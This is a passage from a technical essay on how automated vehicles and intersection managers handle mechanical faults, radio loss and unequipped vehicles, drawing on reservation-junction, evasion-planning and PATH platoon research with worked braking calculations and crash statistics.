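Under this test, the more abruptly a fault changes the car's speed, the sooner it is detected. Suppose the limit is 1 m and the car is travelling at 15 m/s. If the car stops instantly, it is 1 m behind its plan after 0.07 seconds. If its accelerator sticks and it gains speed at 3 m/s², it is 1 m ahead after 0.8 seconds. If it loses power and slows at 1 m/s², it is 1 m behind after 1.4 seconds, by which time it has covered about 20 m, which may be most of the way across. A lower limit would catch these faults sooner, but a limit smaller than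 the position errors the manager already allows in healthy cars would cause frequent false alarms.

### Planning the escape in advance

Dresner and Stone's safeguards keep cars out of the junction but do little for those already inside, which have to brake or swerve on their own. In 2012, Au, Fok and colleagues, including Stone, argued in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* that this last-second swerving can fail in two ways.

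In the paper's example, four cars are in a junction when one of them, B, loses power and stops in the middle. If A, C and D all brake, their momentum carries them into a collision. All the cars would be safe if A turned right and C and D drove on, but A's software does not have this plan. If it wrongly predicts that C will swerve left, it may steer A left too, and A would hit C as C drove on. Each car's choice is reasonable given what its software predicts the other will do, as it was for the two cars on the one-lane street.

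The second problem is a lack of space. If a slow car, E, is ahead of A and to its right, A has no safe move. Even perfect coordination after B's failure would not help, because the junction has no free road left. Au and colleagues conclude that the manager has to reserve room for evasion before it lets a car in.

**The failures.** The manager works from a finite list of mechanical failures whose effects it can predict. The three examples Au and colleagues give are a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator and a loss of power, for instance from an empty tank. The manager represents a car's motion with three equations:

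dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = v tan ψ / L

Here x and y are the position of the car's front, v is its speed, φ is the direction it points in, ψ is the steering angle and L is the distance between its axles. In normal driving, the reservation supplies the car's acceleration and the points it should steer towards. A failure replaces these with others that depend on the car's type, position and speed. The manager can then calculate a broken car's path the same way it calculates a working car's.

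Since a car may arrive slightly early or late, or anywhere within its safety margin, the manager calculates a set of possible paths. Crashes are much harder to predict, so it assumes that colliding cars come to rest within a circle around the point of impact and keeps all other cars out of that circle.

An evasion plan contains one instruction for every car that is inside the junction or too close to stop before it, except cars that have already crashed. Each car either carries on as reserved or steers in a given direction and brakes as hard as it can. For each car, the manager first tries letting it carry on. If that would cause a collision, it tries seven directions, from 60 degrees left to 60 degrees right in steps of 20. If none works, it goes back and changes the instructions of cars it has already planned for.

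A plan that was safe half a second after the failure may be useless two seconds later because every car has moved. The manager therefore needs a plan for each moment when it might detect the failure, up to a fixed maximum delay, plus a short allowance for starting the plan. If detection takes longer than the maximum, the guarantee no longer holds and the cars have to swerve on their own.

When a car requests a reservation, the manager first checks that the tiles on its normal path are free, as before. It then simulates every listed failure at every time step of the crossing and looks for an evasion plan for each moment at which the failure might be detected. If any case has no plan, or the tiles needed for evasion are not free, the manager refuses the car, which has to ask again. Several plans may share the same tiles, because the manager will carry out at most one of them.

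The manager may have to check a large number of cases. Suppose a crossing takes four seconds, the manager uses steps of 0.1 seconds and the list has three failures. One car then has 120 possible incidents. If detection and response together may take one second, each incident needs a search at about ten moments, or about 1,200 searches in all. Each search has up to eight options for every car, so it may have to examine 32,768 combinations with five cars and more than a billion with ten. Au and colleagues point out that few cars fit in a junction at once, which limits the search, but this helps less with the traffic in Dresner and Stone's experiment. If five cars arrive every second and each takes three seconds to cross, 15 are inside at any time. The search stops at the first plan that works, often quickly, but an admission rule with a deadline has to allow for the slow cases.

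The rule also takes up road space, because other cars can't use the tiles kept clear for an evasion. Covering more kinds of failure requires more of these tiles. Au and colleagues leave this trade-off to later work, so their paper doesn't show how much of the reservation system's speed advantage remains under the rule.

The researchers tested one plan on two robots built on radio-controlled car chassis, which approached a small junction at right angles. With no fault, both crossed. When they switched off the first robot's motors inside the junction, the second ran into it. In the third run, the first robot reported its fault, the manager instructed the second to turn left, and the second missed the stalled robot. The demonstration shows that a vehicle can receive and carry out an evasion plan in time. Because it involved a single fault, which the broken robot reported itself, and only one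 other vehicle, it did not test the cameras or the search through many combinations.

Au and colleagues list three failures, which do not include failed brakes or jammed steering, though they call the list partial. For an unlisted failure, the manager can only tell cars to take evasive action or try to work out a plan on the spot. Au and colleagues assume that no two failures happen at nearly the same time, and they do not model pile-ups that spread beyond the first collision circle. They accept that a car right behind the broken one may hit it before any plan starts, so the guarantee covers only cars that have not yet collided. They state as a theorem that their method handles every listed failure for which a valid plan exists, but omit the proof for lack of space.

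### One car at a time

Au and colleagues see no obvious way to prevent collisions after every kind of failure unless only one vehicle is allowed in the junction at a time. Khayatian and colleagues' design comes close to that restriction. It schedules each car so that the previous one can fail in any way without being hit, and therefore needs no list of failures.

The key quantity is the point of no return, the last place from which a car can still stop before the junction. With speed v, hardest braking b, car length l and a total delay ρ for detecting the fault and telling the other cars, its distance from the junction is

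d = v²/(2b) + l/2 + ρ × v_max,

where v_max is the speed limit. The manager does not let a car reach this point until the previous car has left the junction. If the previous car breaks down halfway across, the next can always stop. A similar rule covers a car that accelerates out of control. Either it is so far away that the car ahead will have left before it arrives, or the car ahead can still stop.

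In Dresner and Stone's design, a car that missed the alarm drove on. Khayatian and colleagues also changed this, by having the manager constantly broadcast whether there is an emergency. A car that hears nothing within a set time assumes there is one and brakes, if it can still stop. A radio fault therefore delays cars but does not remove the protection.

In Dresner and Stone's simulator, cars 5 m long travelled at up to 20.1 m/s and braked at 7 m/s². Ignoring the delay ρ, the point of no return is then about 31 m from the junction, or 1.6 seconds away at full speed. Crossing a junction of two 3.5 m lanes takes about another half second. At most one car can therefore enter about every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour for all approaches combined, whereas their three-lane junction handled ten times as many.

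The protection held in the tests. At a junction with one-tenth-scale cars, the researchers made the second car accelerate at different moments, and the two cars never came closer than half a metre. In the full-size simulation, they injected 500 random faults over 20 hours. Of these, 110 could have caused an accident, and none did. But the junction let through more traffic than ordinary traffic lights only at low flows of up to 0.05 cars per second in each lane, or 180 an hour. At higher flows the lights did better. The researchers also assumed that only one vehicle goes rogue at a time and that it never leaves the road. Their proof covers only the junction itself, since a runaway car may hit something on the approach.

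Reservations were attractive because they outperform traffic lights in heavy traffic. Protecting against every single failure removes that advantage, so an intersection that keeps it has to rely on a list of failures to protect against.

### What researchers have tested since

Much of the later work on faults concerns radios and sensors. In *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017) designed an algorithm that lets cars cross without a manager and tolerates an unknown number of communication failures. They found with real data that even closely linked failures delayed the cars only slightly. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) deals with cars whose software receives wrong observations, and notes that most research on robust learned driving software has studied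 single vehicles. In both cases the cars can still steer and brake. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) notes that most evasion plans do not deal with a car that suddenly stops inside the intersection because of a burst tyre or another mechanical failure.

Ormándi's Budapest thesis, *Development and investigation of V2X communication-based control using Mixed-reality methods* (2025), compared five ways of running a junction, including a grid of reservations, in a detailed simulation of the radio link. Noise and lost messages reduced both safety and throughput, and the more complicated methods were affected most. The thesis analyzes how hardware might fail at an automated junction, but the simulations varied the radio noise, the traffic and the attacks on the system. Ormándi recommends that cars be able to fall back on their sensors.

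The thesis also casts doubt on how much reservations speed up traffic. In light traffic without added noise, cars averaged 2.0 m/s under the reservation grid and 12.1 m/s under a simple rule of giving way to the right, which used only ordinary position messages. In heavy traffic, they averaged 2.1 and 3.0 m/s. These results come from one implementation and contradict Dresner and Stone's own simulations, but a junction designer would want to know the reason for the discrepancy before accepting the risks of a tight schedule.

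*Resilient Intersection Management With Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance (2021)* studies the aftermath of a failure, which Dresner and Stone left for later. It models a junction in Manhattan with an obstacle in it. The manager knows where the obstacle is, and each car calculates a path around it and reserves the tiles for that path. The junction kept 94 to 99 per cent of its normal throughput, compared with 65 to 90 per cent under traffic lights and ordinary reservations. This is a good reason to keep a junction open when a car stalls in it. The method does not help in the first few seconds after a failure, when the manager may not yet have detected the obstacle.

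A failure can also leave healthy cars stuck. *A-DRIVE* (2022) describes how a control, communication or positioning fault can lead each of several cars to calculate that it has the lower priority, so that they all wait. In its proposed recovery method, the cars exchange their positions and costs and work out which should go first and which should back up, so some cars still have to reverse even when all of them follow the same protocol. If the cars detect a vehicle without a radio, they rely on their own sensors instead.

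The pile-up happened because cars ignored their own sensors, which newer designs mostly avoid. In *A safe and robust autonomous intersection management system*, the manager assigns each car a speed, and the car follows it while using its sensors to avoid collisions. Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues tested a similar approach on public roads in Braunschweig, Germany, in *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, and describe the trial as the first of its kind. A roadside computer sent complete trajectories to two research cars at a junction with traffic lights and ordinary traffic. Each car followed a trajectory only if it passed the car's own safety checks, and kept a backup trajectory in case the messages stopped.

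The median time between a car's position message and the matching trajectory was 49 milliseconds, and the maximum was 69. No trajectory message was lost while the car was in the managed area. A car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre in 69 milliseconds, so a roadside computer that had detected a breakdown could probably warn other cars quickly. The trial did not test this, because neither car broke down. Conditions were also favourable, with no sudden occlusions or deliberate loss of messages.

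*CoSafe* (November 2026) goes further by letting a roadside unit override a car. The cars send their intended trajectories, and the unit predicts how all the traffic will move. It checks this prediction for collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and stalling, and sends a replacement trajectory to any car it classifies as unsafe. The safety argument depends on the unit perceiving the scene accurately and on each car staying within a bounded distance of the trajectory it receives. A car with no brakes fails the second condition, and a replacement trajectory will not stop it.

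## Mechanical failure in moving traffic

On an open road, no intersection manager compares each car with its schedule, so the earliest evidence of a fault usually comes from the failing car's own motion sensors. When the car's software commands braking at 3 m/s², they show within a few tenths of a second whether the car is slowing at that rate. A large difference points to a fault, but a small one is ambiguous, because a car that loses 1 m/s² of acceleration may have a failing motor or may have started up a 10 per cent slope.

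Whether the car can then broadcast a new plan depends on which parts still work. Lygeros, Godbole and Broucke studied this in the 1990s for California PATH, a transport research programme at Berkeley. Their paper, *Design of an Extended Architecture for Degraded Modes of Operation of AHS*, concerns automated highway systems, which are roads with lanes reserved for computer-driven cars. In their design, the software records whether each part the car needs is working, including the brakes, the throttle, the steering, and each sensor and radio link. Every manoeuvre requires certain parts, so as soon as one fails, the software can work out which manoeuvres are still possible and choose a response.

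### What each fault does to the plan

A car's path is easiest to predict when the failure is a loss of power. The car falls behind its broadcast plan, but it stays in its lane and slows at a rate that its sensors can measure. Its brakes and steering still work if they have their own power supply, so the car can broadcast a new plan in its next message that ends in a stop. Lygeros and colleagues prescribe a "gentle stop", in which the car brakes lightly to disturb the traffic behind as little as possible.

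Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymos idling in Fourth of July traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, although a draining battery should give plenty of warning. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, wrote of people stuck inside. Lygeros and colleagues put a car that is low on fuel in a milder class than one that has run out, because it can still leave the highway without help, which a car in gridlock cannot do.

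A stuck throttle makes a car run ahead of its plan, though its motion sensors should detect the fault before it gets far ahead. Brakes are normally stronger than the motor. If they could slow the car at 8 m/s² on their own, they would still slow it at about 5 m/s² against a motor that would otherwise accelerate it at 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car would stop in 40 m instead of 25 m, and it could broadcast that longer stop as its new plan.

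A burst tyre drags back one side of a car, so the car departs from its plan sideways as well as lengthwise. For the first second or so, its path depends on how quickly the steering corrects the pull, and nobody can forecast it well. A pressure sensor can detect the burst almost at once, but a warning comes too late for a car alongside. Once the steering has regained control, the car can broadcast a limited plan, such as staying in its lane while it slows. PATH's engineers had developed steering software for blowouts and were testing it when Lygeros and colleagues wrote. Under their design, the car then takes the next exit, and its neighbours open gaps for its lane changes.

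Brake faults are the hardest to detect in time because a car gives little sign of them until it brakes. Its plan to continue at 20 m/s remains accurate until the software first commands a stop. A pressure sensor may reveal a burst brake line, but a partial loss of braking can stay hidden for much longer. Brakes whose maximum deceleration has fallen from 8 to 4 m/s² can still make every ordinary stop at 2 or 3 m/s² and fall short only in an emergency. If the brakes on one side weaken more than those on the other, the car also pulls sideways when it slows.

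After a total loss of braking, a car's new path is easy to forecast because the car keeps going. The car in the earlier example, which should have stopped at a junction 37.5 m ahead, reaches it in 2.5 seconds. If the car's software detects the failure within half a second, cross traffic has about two seconds' warning.

A car that loses steering needs to brake as hard as it can. Lygeros and colleagues prescribe this "crash stop", and simple geometry supports it. If the wheels lock straight ahead on a bend of radius R, the car is about s²/2R from the centre of its lane after s metres. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that stops from 20 m/s in 25 m drifts 0.6 m and stays in its lane. If it brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it travels 100 m and drifts 10 m. On a 200 m bend, even the hardest stop leaves it 1.6 m from the centre,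 partly outside its lane. If the wheels locked at a known angle, the car's software could calculate and broadcast this path, but nobody could change it.

### How often vehicles fail

Between 2005 and 2007, investigators from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and recorded a "critical reason" for each, often the last failure in the chain of events. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018), the critical reason was the driver in 94 per cent of crashes and a vehicle fault in about 2 per cent, an estimated 44,000 crashes nationwide. Tyres and wheels accounted for 35 per cent of the vehicle faults, brakes for 22 per cent, and steering, suspension, transmission and engine together for 3 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent were other or unknown faults. These shares are imprecise, and the true figure for brakes could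 be from about 7 to 37 per cent.

The regulator warns that a critical reason is not necessarily the cause of a crash. Tyres, for example, were the critical reason in about 0.7 per cent of all the crashes, but a separate NHTSA analysis of the same survey, reported by Automotive Fleet (2012), found that in 9 per cent at least one vehicle had a tyre problem beforehand. NHTSA counted 511 deaths in tyre-related crashes in 2024, about 1.3 per cent of the 39,254 road deaths listed in IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*. Such counts depend heavily on method, and the trade magazine ISHN reported a critic's finding that an earlier NHTSA method had missed about two-thirds of tyre-related deaths.

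These figures are shares of crashes, not faults per mile, so they do not give a failure rate for driverless cars. If automation prevented every crash attributed to a driver and changed nothing else, the share attributed to vehicle faults would rise from 2 to about 31 per cent without any part failing more often. The investigators also inspected mainly the outside of the vehicles, so they would have missed most faults in wiring, sensors or computers, which a driverless car depends on far more than a conventional car does.

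Human drivers also keep some faults out of the crash statistics, because they can feel a soft brake pedal or hear a wheel scraping and take the car to a garage. A driverless car needs a sensor or a depot mechanic to detect the same problem. Fleet cars may get better maintenance than private ones, but they also cover many more miles a year, and the survey cannot show which effect is larger. The survey also covered only crashes to which an ambulance was sent, so it would not include a Waymo stranded with a flat battery.

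Robotaxis have little experience of faults at motorway speeds. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, and the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide.

### When the leader brakes harder than it promised

In the car-following example, both cars were travelling at 20 m/s, and the follower shortened its gap from 40 m to 15.4 m because the leader had broadcast that it would never brake harder than 4 m/s². But the leader might brake at 8 m/s², either for a child in the road or because a fault has jammed its brakes on. Hitchcock (1992), in *Methods of Analysis of IVHS Safety*, a PATH report on "intelligent vehicle highway systems", expected faults of this kind. Engineers tend to design brakes that fail "on", which is safe for the car itself but not for the car behind.

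The leader stops in 25 m, so the follower has 25 + 15.4 = 40.4 m to stop. As before, the follower covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake.

- With brakes that reach 8 m/s², it needs another 27.6 m, or 37.8 m in all. It stops with 2.6 m to spare.
- With brakes that reach only 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m, or about 65 m in all. It hits the leader 2.2 seconds after the leader started braking, at a speed difference of about 42 km/h.

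The follower avoids a collision only if it can brake at 7.3 m/s² or more. As shown earlier, a follower that can reliably brake at 8 m/s² can keep an even shorter gap without a promise, so a follower that can brake hard enough to avoid the collision did not need the promise.

A fault message would not have prevented the follower with weaker brakes from crashing. Even if the follower had started braking at the same instant as the leader, it would have needed 50 m to stop. It would still have hit the leader at about 32 km/h, though the crash would have been less serious.

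Some faults stop a car even faster. Hitchcock mentions a seized engine and a broken transmission shaft that falls onto the road, and suggests that designers use a sudden deceleration of 1 g (9.8 m/s²) as a standard case. At that rate, the leader stops in 20.4 m, and the follower with good brakes needs about 2 m more room than it has.

### Closely spaced platoons

PATH's automated highway relied on this even more. Cars would travel in platoons of up to 20, between 1 and 5 m apart, with about 30 m or more between platoons. The researchers hoped this would increase a lane's capacity up to fourfold.

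The argument for such short gaps, which Hitchcock credits to Steven Shladover, a PATH researcher, is that cars very close together cannot hit each other hard. Suppose two cars travelling at 20 m/s brake at the same moment, the front one at 8 m/s² and the rear one at 4 m/s². If the front car is still moving when they collide, the speed difference is √(2 × 4 × g), where g is the initial gap in metres. This is 2.8 m/s for a 1 m gap, 6.3 m/s for 5 m and 10 m/s for 12.5 m. Beyond 12.5 m the impact becomes weaker, and at 25 m the cars do not touch, so the most dangerous gaps are in the middle of the range. Hitchcock notes that injuries become progressively more likely above about 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

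In normal operation, the cars coordinate their braking by radio and the leader brakes no harder than its followers can, so they do not collide. Godbole and Lygeros (2000), in *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems*, calculated what would happen if a fault made coordination impossible. They assumed that each car in a five-car platoon travelling at 25 m/s braked as hard as it could, and that the order to brake took 0.05 seconds to pass from one car to the next. They took the cars' braking abilities from consumer tests of passenger cars. The table gives averages, except for the worst impact.

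| Gap between cars | Chance of no collision | Collisions per car | Chance of an impact above 3 m/s | Worst impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.1% | 1.13 | 1.2% | 5.1 m/s |
| 2 m | 3.3% | 0.78 | 11% | 7.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 19% | 0.53 | 21% | 8.6 m/s |
| 5 m | 48% | 0.27 | 51% | 7.7 m/s |

With a 1 m gap, the cars almost always collided but rarely hard. With a 5 m gap, they avoided a collision about half the time, but the impacts were much harder. The researchers treated impacts of up to 3 m/s as acceptable. Longer platoons had more collisions and harder ones. Less springy bumpers made collisions more frequent but milder. The model kept every car in its lane after an impact, so it leaves out damaged cars veering into the next lane.

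Hitchcock proposed a fence between automated lanes, since a crashed platoon could otherwise veer into the path of another. To keep collisions from spreading between platoons, Godbole and Lygeros had to widen the gaps between them, which removed most of the extra capacity. They found that cars travelling separately could reach about 5,000 vehicles an hour per lane if they had measured their own braking ability. That was more than twice the flow of human traffic and comparable to five-car platoons, and the cars never collided in the emergencies they considered. Without such measurements, the gaps might have to be as long as 150 m.

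These results suggest that a car's braking ability may be more useful to the car behind than its planned path. The path shows what the car will do if all goes well, while the braking ability limits how suddenly it can depart from that path. But the reported braking ability can also become out of date, for example if the brakes weaken after the last time the car used them fully.

Hitchcock also planned for an obstacle that appears too close for an orderly stop. In "stop mode", a platoon brakes only as hard as its cars can while keeping their spacing, which he estimated at about 0.3 g on a dry road. In "crashstop mode", it loses as much speed as possible before reaching the obstacle, even if its own cars damage each other, to replace one severe collision with several mild ones. From 25 m/s, a platoon needs about 106 m to stop at 0.3 g, while a single car braking at 8 m/s² needs 39 m. At that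 speed, crashstop mode is for obstacles less than about 106 m away.

The PATH researchers designed an "aided stop" for a car without brakes. The car ahead brakes gently so that the faulty car runs into it from behind, then stops both cars with its own brakes. Two cars of equal mass with one working set of brakes slow at half the usual rate, so they would need about 78 m to stop from 25 m/s instead of 39 m. If the faulty car leads its platoon, the last car of the platoon ahead drops back to help.

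Godbole, Lygeros and colleagues (1996), in *Towards a Fault Tolerant AHS Design Part II*, designed the messages for these manoeuvres and checked them with COSPAN, a program that tests protocol logic. Requests from a faulty car override ordinary manoeuvres, so the car does not have to wait for a neighbour to finish a lane change. The check confirmed that the cars never wait for one another indefinitely, and that the faulty car always stops or leaves the highway. The check did not cover the physics, so it could not show whether the cars would collide.

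In the same study, Godbole and colleagues examined a safety target derived from Hitchcock's work, which required that up to three faults close together never cause a high-speed collision. They used counterexamples to show that no design could meet it. The system, including the aided stop, was never used in public traffic. According to Shladover's *An Automated Highway System as the Platform for Defining Fault-Tolerant Automotive Architectures*, automated highways had not advanced beyond the test track.

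### A breakdown in the one-lane street

At low speed, a breakdown is more likely to trap cars than to injure anyone. On the 60 m street with room for one car, A has priority and B waits at the far end. A third car, C, follows 10 m behind A. Halfway through, A loses power, and its software brakes it gently at 1 m/s². From 5 m/s, it rolls another 12.5 m and stops 42.5 m into the street.

B is in no danger. A's last plan showed the street free from 12 seconds, but B stays where it is because a permission lasts until the other car has left. C cannot get past and has to reverse about 35 m to get out, which takes 14 seconds at 2.5 m/s. If a fourth car has followed C into the street, that car has to back out first.

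PATH's designers worked out the same procedure for a highway, where the queue behind a stopped car clears from the back. Roadside computers first divert approaching traffic into other lanes, leaving an empty space behind the queue. The last few cars then reverse into that space to give themselves room to accelerate, and merge into a gap the computers have opened in the next lane. Hitchcock had already noted that cars trapped between fences would need to reverse under automatic control.

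When a breakdown makes the broadcast plan fail, cars again need the improvised manoeuvres that advocates of broadcasting want to make unnecessary. None of the plans that A, B and C shared before the fault included reversing. C can still broadcast its new plan to back out, but this helps the recovery only if C can carry out a manoeuvre that it would never need when the system works. Engineers therefore can't remove reversing and swerving from the software just because cars now share their plans.

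### Spare parts, warnings and planned stops

The most direct remedy for a mechanical fault is a second part that does the same job. Hitchcock wanted duplicated brakes, or some other form of redundancy, and took his model from aviation. US rules require aircraft designers to assume that any single part may fail during any flight, however unlikely. Duplicated brakes, steering motors and power supplies deal with faults that would otherwise leave a car unable to stop or turn. Duplication also allows a milder response to a fault. Lygeros and colleagues list a single failure in a duplicated set of sensors among the faults after which a car can leave the highway without help.

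A second brake system does little to protect against tyre failure, because both systems act through the same four tyres. Redundancy also helps less if one event can disable both systems. Suppose each of two brake systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and a failure lasts for the remainder of that hour. If the failures are independent, both systems are out together in about one hour in 10 billion. If just 1 per cent of failures affect both systems, for instance through a shared power supply, both are out in about one hour in 10 million, a thousand times as often. The car also has to test each system separately, or one could fail unnoticed and leave it without a backup.

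A fault message can help nearby cars when the fault takes a few seconds to become dangerous. This covers most losses of power, a stuck throttle, brakes that fail well before a junction, and steering that fails on a straight road before a bend. A message helps much less with a burst tyre or a seized engine, because the nearest cars have no time to use it. A car skidding on a burst tyre cannot forecast a new trajectory, but it can still broadcast which parts have stopped working, or that it can no longer brake harder than 3 m/s². The transmitter needs its own power supply so that it can still send the warning after a total loss of power.

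Each broadcast trajectory could also allow for a fault by ending in a complete stop that the car could still make with weakened brakes, and neighbouring vehicles could keep the space needed for that stop free. The test vehicles in Braunschweig carried a backup trajectory in case the roadside computer's messages stopped, and the same idea can cover faults. At 72 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 50 m, so a five-second plan is just long enough to include it. At 120 km/h, the same stop takes 8.3 seconds and 139 m, so the plan would have to be longer.

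A planned stop works after a loss of power, after a partial loss of braking, and after most burst tyres once the car is back under control. After a total loss of braking, it works only if the car has a second set of brakes, and after a loss of steering, only if the road is fairly straight. Neighbouring vehicles also have to leave space in case the car brakes weakly, and that space is close to what they would save by trusting its plan.

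### Where a broken car should stop

A car that has lost its main brakes but still has its spare set can choose where to stop. The stopped state is called the minimal risk condition, and the dispute over it predates robotaxis. Godbole and colleagues acknowledged that the simplest way to meet a safety requirement would be to stop any faulty car as soon as possible and wait for a tow truck. Stopping immediately leaves less time for a second fault and is easier to verify. They chose instead to keep the car moving to the next exit whenever possible because they expected this to disrupt traffic less, though they conceded that this would be hard to prove.

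Smith's proposed minimum standard would limit the first approach, because a car would fail the standard if it paused in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also reports that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would describe a car stopped in traffic more accurately but would not settle whether the car should be there.

His comparison with a human driver gives different answers for different faults. A robotaxi that stops in the middle lane when its motor dies would meet the standard, because a person would stop there too. A person with a flat tyre or one failed brake circuit would normally drive slowly to the shoulder, so a robotaxi should not stop in the lane for those faults. If the steering fails, either should stop at once. Even a permissible stop leaves an obstacle that the car cannot remove, and Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley want emergency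 plans to account for retrieval crews being overwhelmed.

If its wheels still turned freely, A could have coasted out of the one-lane street. On level ground, friction would slow it by perhaps 0.2 m/s², so from 5 m/s it could roll more than 60 m, and it needed only 35 m to clear the street. Instead, it stopped gently as soon as the fault appeared and blocked the street.

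## Vehicles and people that send no messages

A, B and C all had working radios on the one-lane street, but most vehicles on real streets have none, so they cannot receive a broadcast plan.

If a share p of vehicles can send and read the messages, and vehicles meet at random, the chance that any two that meet can exchange plans is p². With 10 per cent of vehicles equipped, that is 1 per cent. The chance that all the vehicles are equipped is lower for manoeuvres that involve more of them. A merge usually involves three, the joining car and the cars on either side of the gap, and a busy junction may involve five or more.

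| Share of vehicles equipped | Both of two | All of three | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

The second column understates the benefit to the owner of an equipped car, because the car already has one of the two radios needed. When 10 per cent of vehicles are equipped, one in ten of that car's encounters is with another equipped vehicle.

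Radios are concentrated in newer cars and, if robotaxis carry them, in the districts where robotaxis work, so equipped vehicles meet more often than they would if traffic mixed at random. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles on half of a city's streets are equipped and none on the other half, with equal traffic on both. The city's average is 10 per cent, but both vehicles are equipped in 2 per cent of encounters, compared with 1 per cent under random mixing. Incompatible radios reduce the share of encounters in which vehicles can exchange messages. If the equipped vehicles are evenly divided between Wi-Fi-based and cellular radios, half of the pairs of equipped vehicles cannot decode each other's messages.

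This calculation leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and animals. A phone or a device on a bicycle could broadcast its position, and NHTSA (2024) describes American research on including pedestrians and small vehicles such as scooters in connected systems. But a pedestrian has no computed trajectory to send, and may not yet have decided whether to cross.

### One human driver in a line of cars

An unequipped vehicle also makes the plans of the equipped vehicles around it less reliable. Suppose three equipped cars, B, C and D, follow a human driver at 15 m/s. B broadcasts a plan to hold that speed for the next five seconds. The human driver then brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, and B slows to match. Five seconds after its broadcast, B is about 16 m behind the position it announced. C had planned around B's plan and D around C's, so all three have to calculate and send new ones. If D had agreed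 to open a gap for a joining car, those two cars may have to negotiate again.

B has departed from its plan much as it would after losing power, though nothing has broken down. It could avoid the false forecast by broadcasting limits instead of a single path, such as a speed between 9 and 15 m/s. Its neighbours could rely on those limits, but after five seconds the range of possible positions would be 30 m long. Wang and colleagues, who developed messages of this kind, expect traffic to remain mixed for decades and note that negotiation may not always be feasible in it.

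Radio messages pass over unequipped cars, so a few equipped cars in a line of traffic can still warn one another of a stop ahead, even when they are too scattered to coordinate a manoeuvre.

### Human drivers at a junction run by reservations

Human drivers are a harder problem for a reservation system, because they cannot request a reservation or follow one to the tenth of a second. Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for these drivers. In their system, automated cars may cross on red if they can reserve tiles that no human driver with a green light could need.

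Green lights are inefficient because they reserve the road for much longer than a car occupies it. A car 5 m long, travelling at 20 m/s, passes a given point in a quarter of a second. A 30-second green light keeps that point clear of conflicting traffic for 120 times as long, whether one human driver uses it or fifteen.

Dresner and Stone simulated a junction with three lanes in each direction and tried two ways of running its lights. The first worked like ordinary traffic lights. When half of the drivers were human, automated cars had slightly shorter delays than human drivers, who waited no longer than they would have at ordinary lights. Average delay fell only modestly as the share of human drivers dropped to 10 per cent. Dresner and Stone acknowledge that with many human drivers the scheme "cannot offer much of a performance benefit" over traffic lights.

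The second way, meant for when fewer than 10 per cent of drivers are human, gives a green light to one lane at a time. This leaves far more of the junction free for reservations, and average delay falls sharply. But human drivers can wait a long time, because each lane has to wait for all the others. The junction has 12 approach lanes, so if each green light and the pause after it took 8 seconds, a driver who just missed one would wait 88 seconds. In the simulations with 5 per cent human drivers, these drivers waited longer than at ordinary traffic lights when there was little traffic, and less only when traffic was heavy.

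Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to the other 95 per cent far outweighs this delay. That is probably right in total minutes. But the drivers who wait would mostly be people who could not afford a newer car or did not want one, and a city would have to defend the arrangement to them. The paper's claim that nobody would have a reason to oppose the system applies to the first kind of lights, which brings little gain.

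The simulator also contained only vehicles. One arm of that junction is six lanes wide, or about 21 m, so a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s needs 17.5 seconds to cross it. At the traffic level of the failure experiments, five cars a second across the whole junction, about 44 cars would drive over that crossing in that time. The manager could close the lanes one at a time as the pedestrian moved, but cars would then pass just in front of and behind someone who might stop or turn back.

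Sharing paths can also slow cars slightly at junctions without lights. Hirata, Tsukada and colleagues (2021), in *Roadside-assisted Cooperative Planning using Future Path Sharing for Autonomous Driving*, simulated two automated cars approaching a junction where neither could see the other. Each car's software treated the path it received as a moving obstacle. With path sharing alone, the average crossing time rose from 36.5 to more than 37 seconds. The researchers then added a roadside computer that collected the paths and adjusted the cars' speeds. It slowed a car if two paths conflicted within the next five seconds, and told a car to accelerate to the speed limit if it found no conflict within ten. This cut crossing times by 23 to 28 per cent compared with cars that did not communicate.

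The computer looks for conflicts only among the paths that cars have sent. If the second car had been an ordinary one with a human driver, it would have sent no path, and the computer could have told the first car to speed up towards a hidden junction that the second was about to enter. Such a system needs roadside cameras or radar as well as a radio.

### Treating the unequipped car as a rogue

The Arizona State design does use cameras, to detect "rogue" cars that deviate from their schedules. Aviral Shrivastava, the laboratory's leader, told ASU News (*Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues*) that automated and human-driven cars will share the road for a long time. A rogue may simply have swerved to avoid something on the approach or misreported its own speed. The manager resumes normal operation once the rogue has left.

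The design compares each car's position with its expected position. A human driver without a radio has no expected position, so the manager would have to treat every such driver as a rogue from the moment a camera detected the car.

The junction might well stay safe, because the schedule always leaves the next car room to stop, but it would be in a state of emergency much of the time. The simulation averaged only 25 faults an hour. A junction with four approach lanes, each carrying 180 cars an hour, would receive 72 human drivers an hour if they made up 10 per cent of traffic. At 30 per cent it would receive 216, or one every 17 seconds. Some would arrive together, but the safety proof allows for only one rogue car at a time. The method suits a junction where nearly every car is equipped and rogue cars are rare.

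### Reporting what others cannot see

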